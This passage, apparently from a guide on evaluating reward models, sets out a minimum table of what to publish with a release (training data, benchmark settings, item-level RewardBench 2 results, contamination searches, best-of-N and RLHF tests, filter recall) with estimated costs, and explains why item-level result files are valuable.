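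### A minimum set

The costs in this table are rough estimates for a model of about 8 billion parameters, except for the running times that Ai2 published for RewardBench 2. The first four rows apply to every release, and each remaining row applies only to releases that make the claim it covers.

| What to publish | When | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, training datasets, and any model that wrote or judged the data | Always | Under an hour if the team kept records |
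| Benchmark version, test code and all settings, including a classifier's threshold, mode and policy | Always | Under an hour |
| Results for each test item, with an error range | Always | Minutes of computing for RewardBench 2, plus a small file |
| Overlap search, with the number of matches left | Always, even if the answer is "not searched" | Hours of computing, and perhaps a day to inspect matches |
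| The runner-up's results on the same items | "Ranks first" | From minutes to an hour or so of computing |
| Best-of-N test with a named language model | "Suits best-of-N" | Several hours on one graphics processor |
| Training runs with a named language model and a rival reward model | "Suits RLHF" | Days on a server with several graphics processors |
| Recall and false alarms by type on whole held-out datasets | "Safe to deploy as a filter" | Little computing, but the team gives up that data for training |

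The table omits outside replication because a replication the developer arranges in advance isn't independent. The developer can make replication easier by publishing working code, and can write "none yet" until somebody replicates the result.

Publishing a file of item-level results (the third row) is worthwhile even for a team that does little else. Outsiders can then calculate error ranges, compare two models on the same items, and remove items later found to be contaminated, without running the model again.
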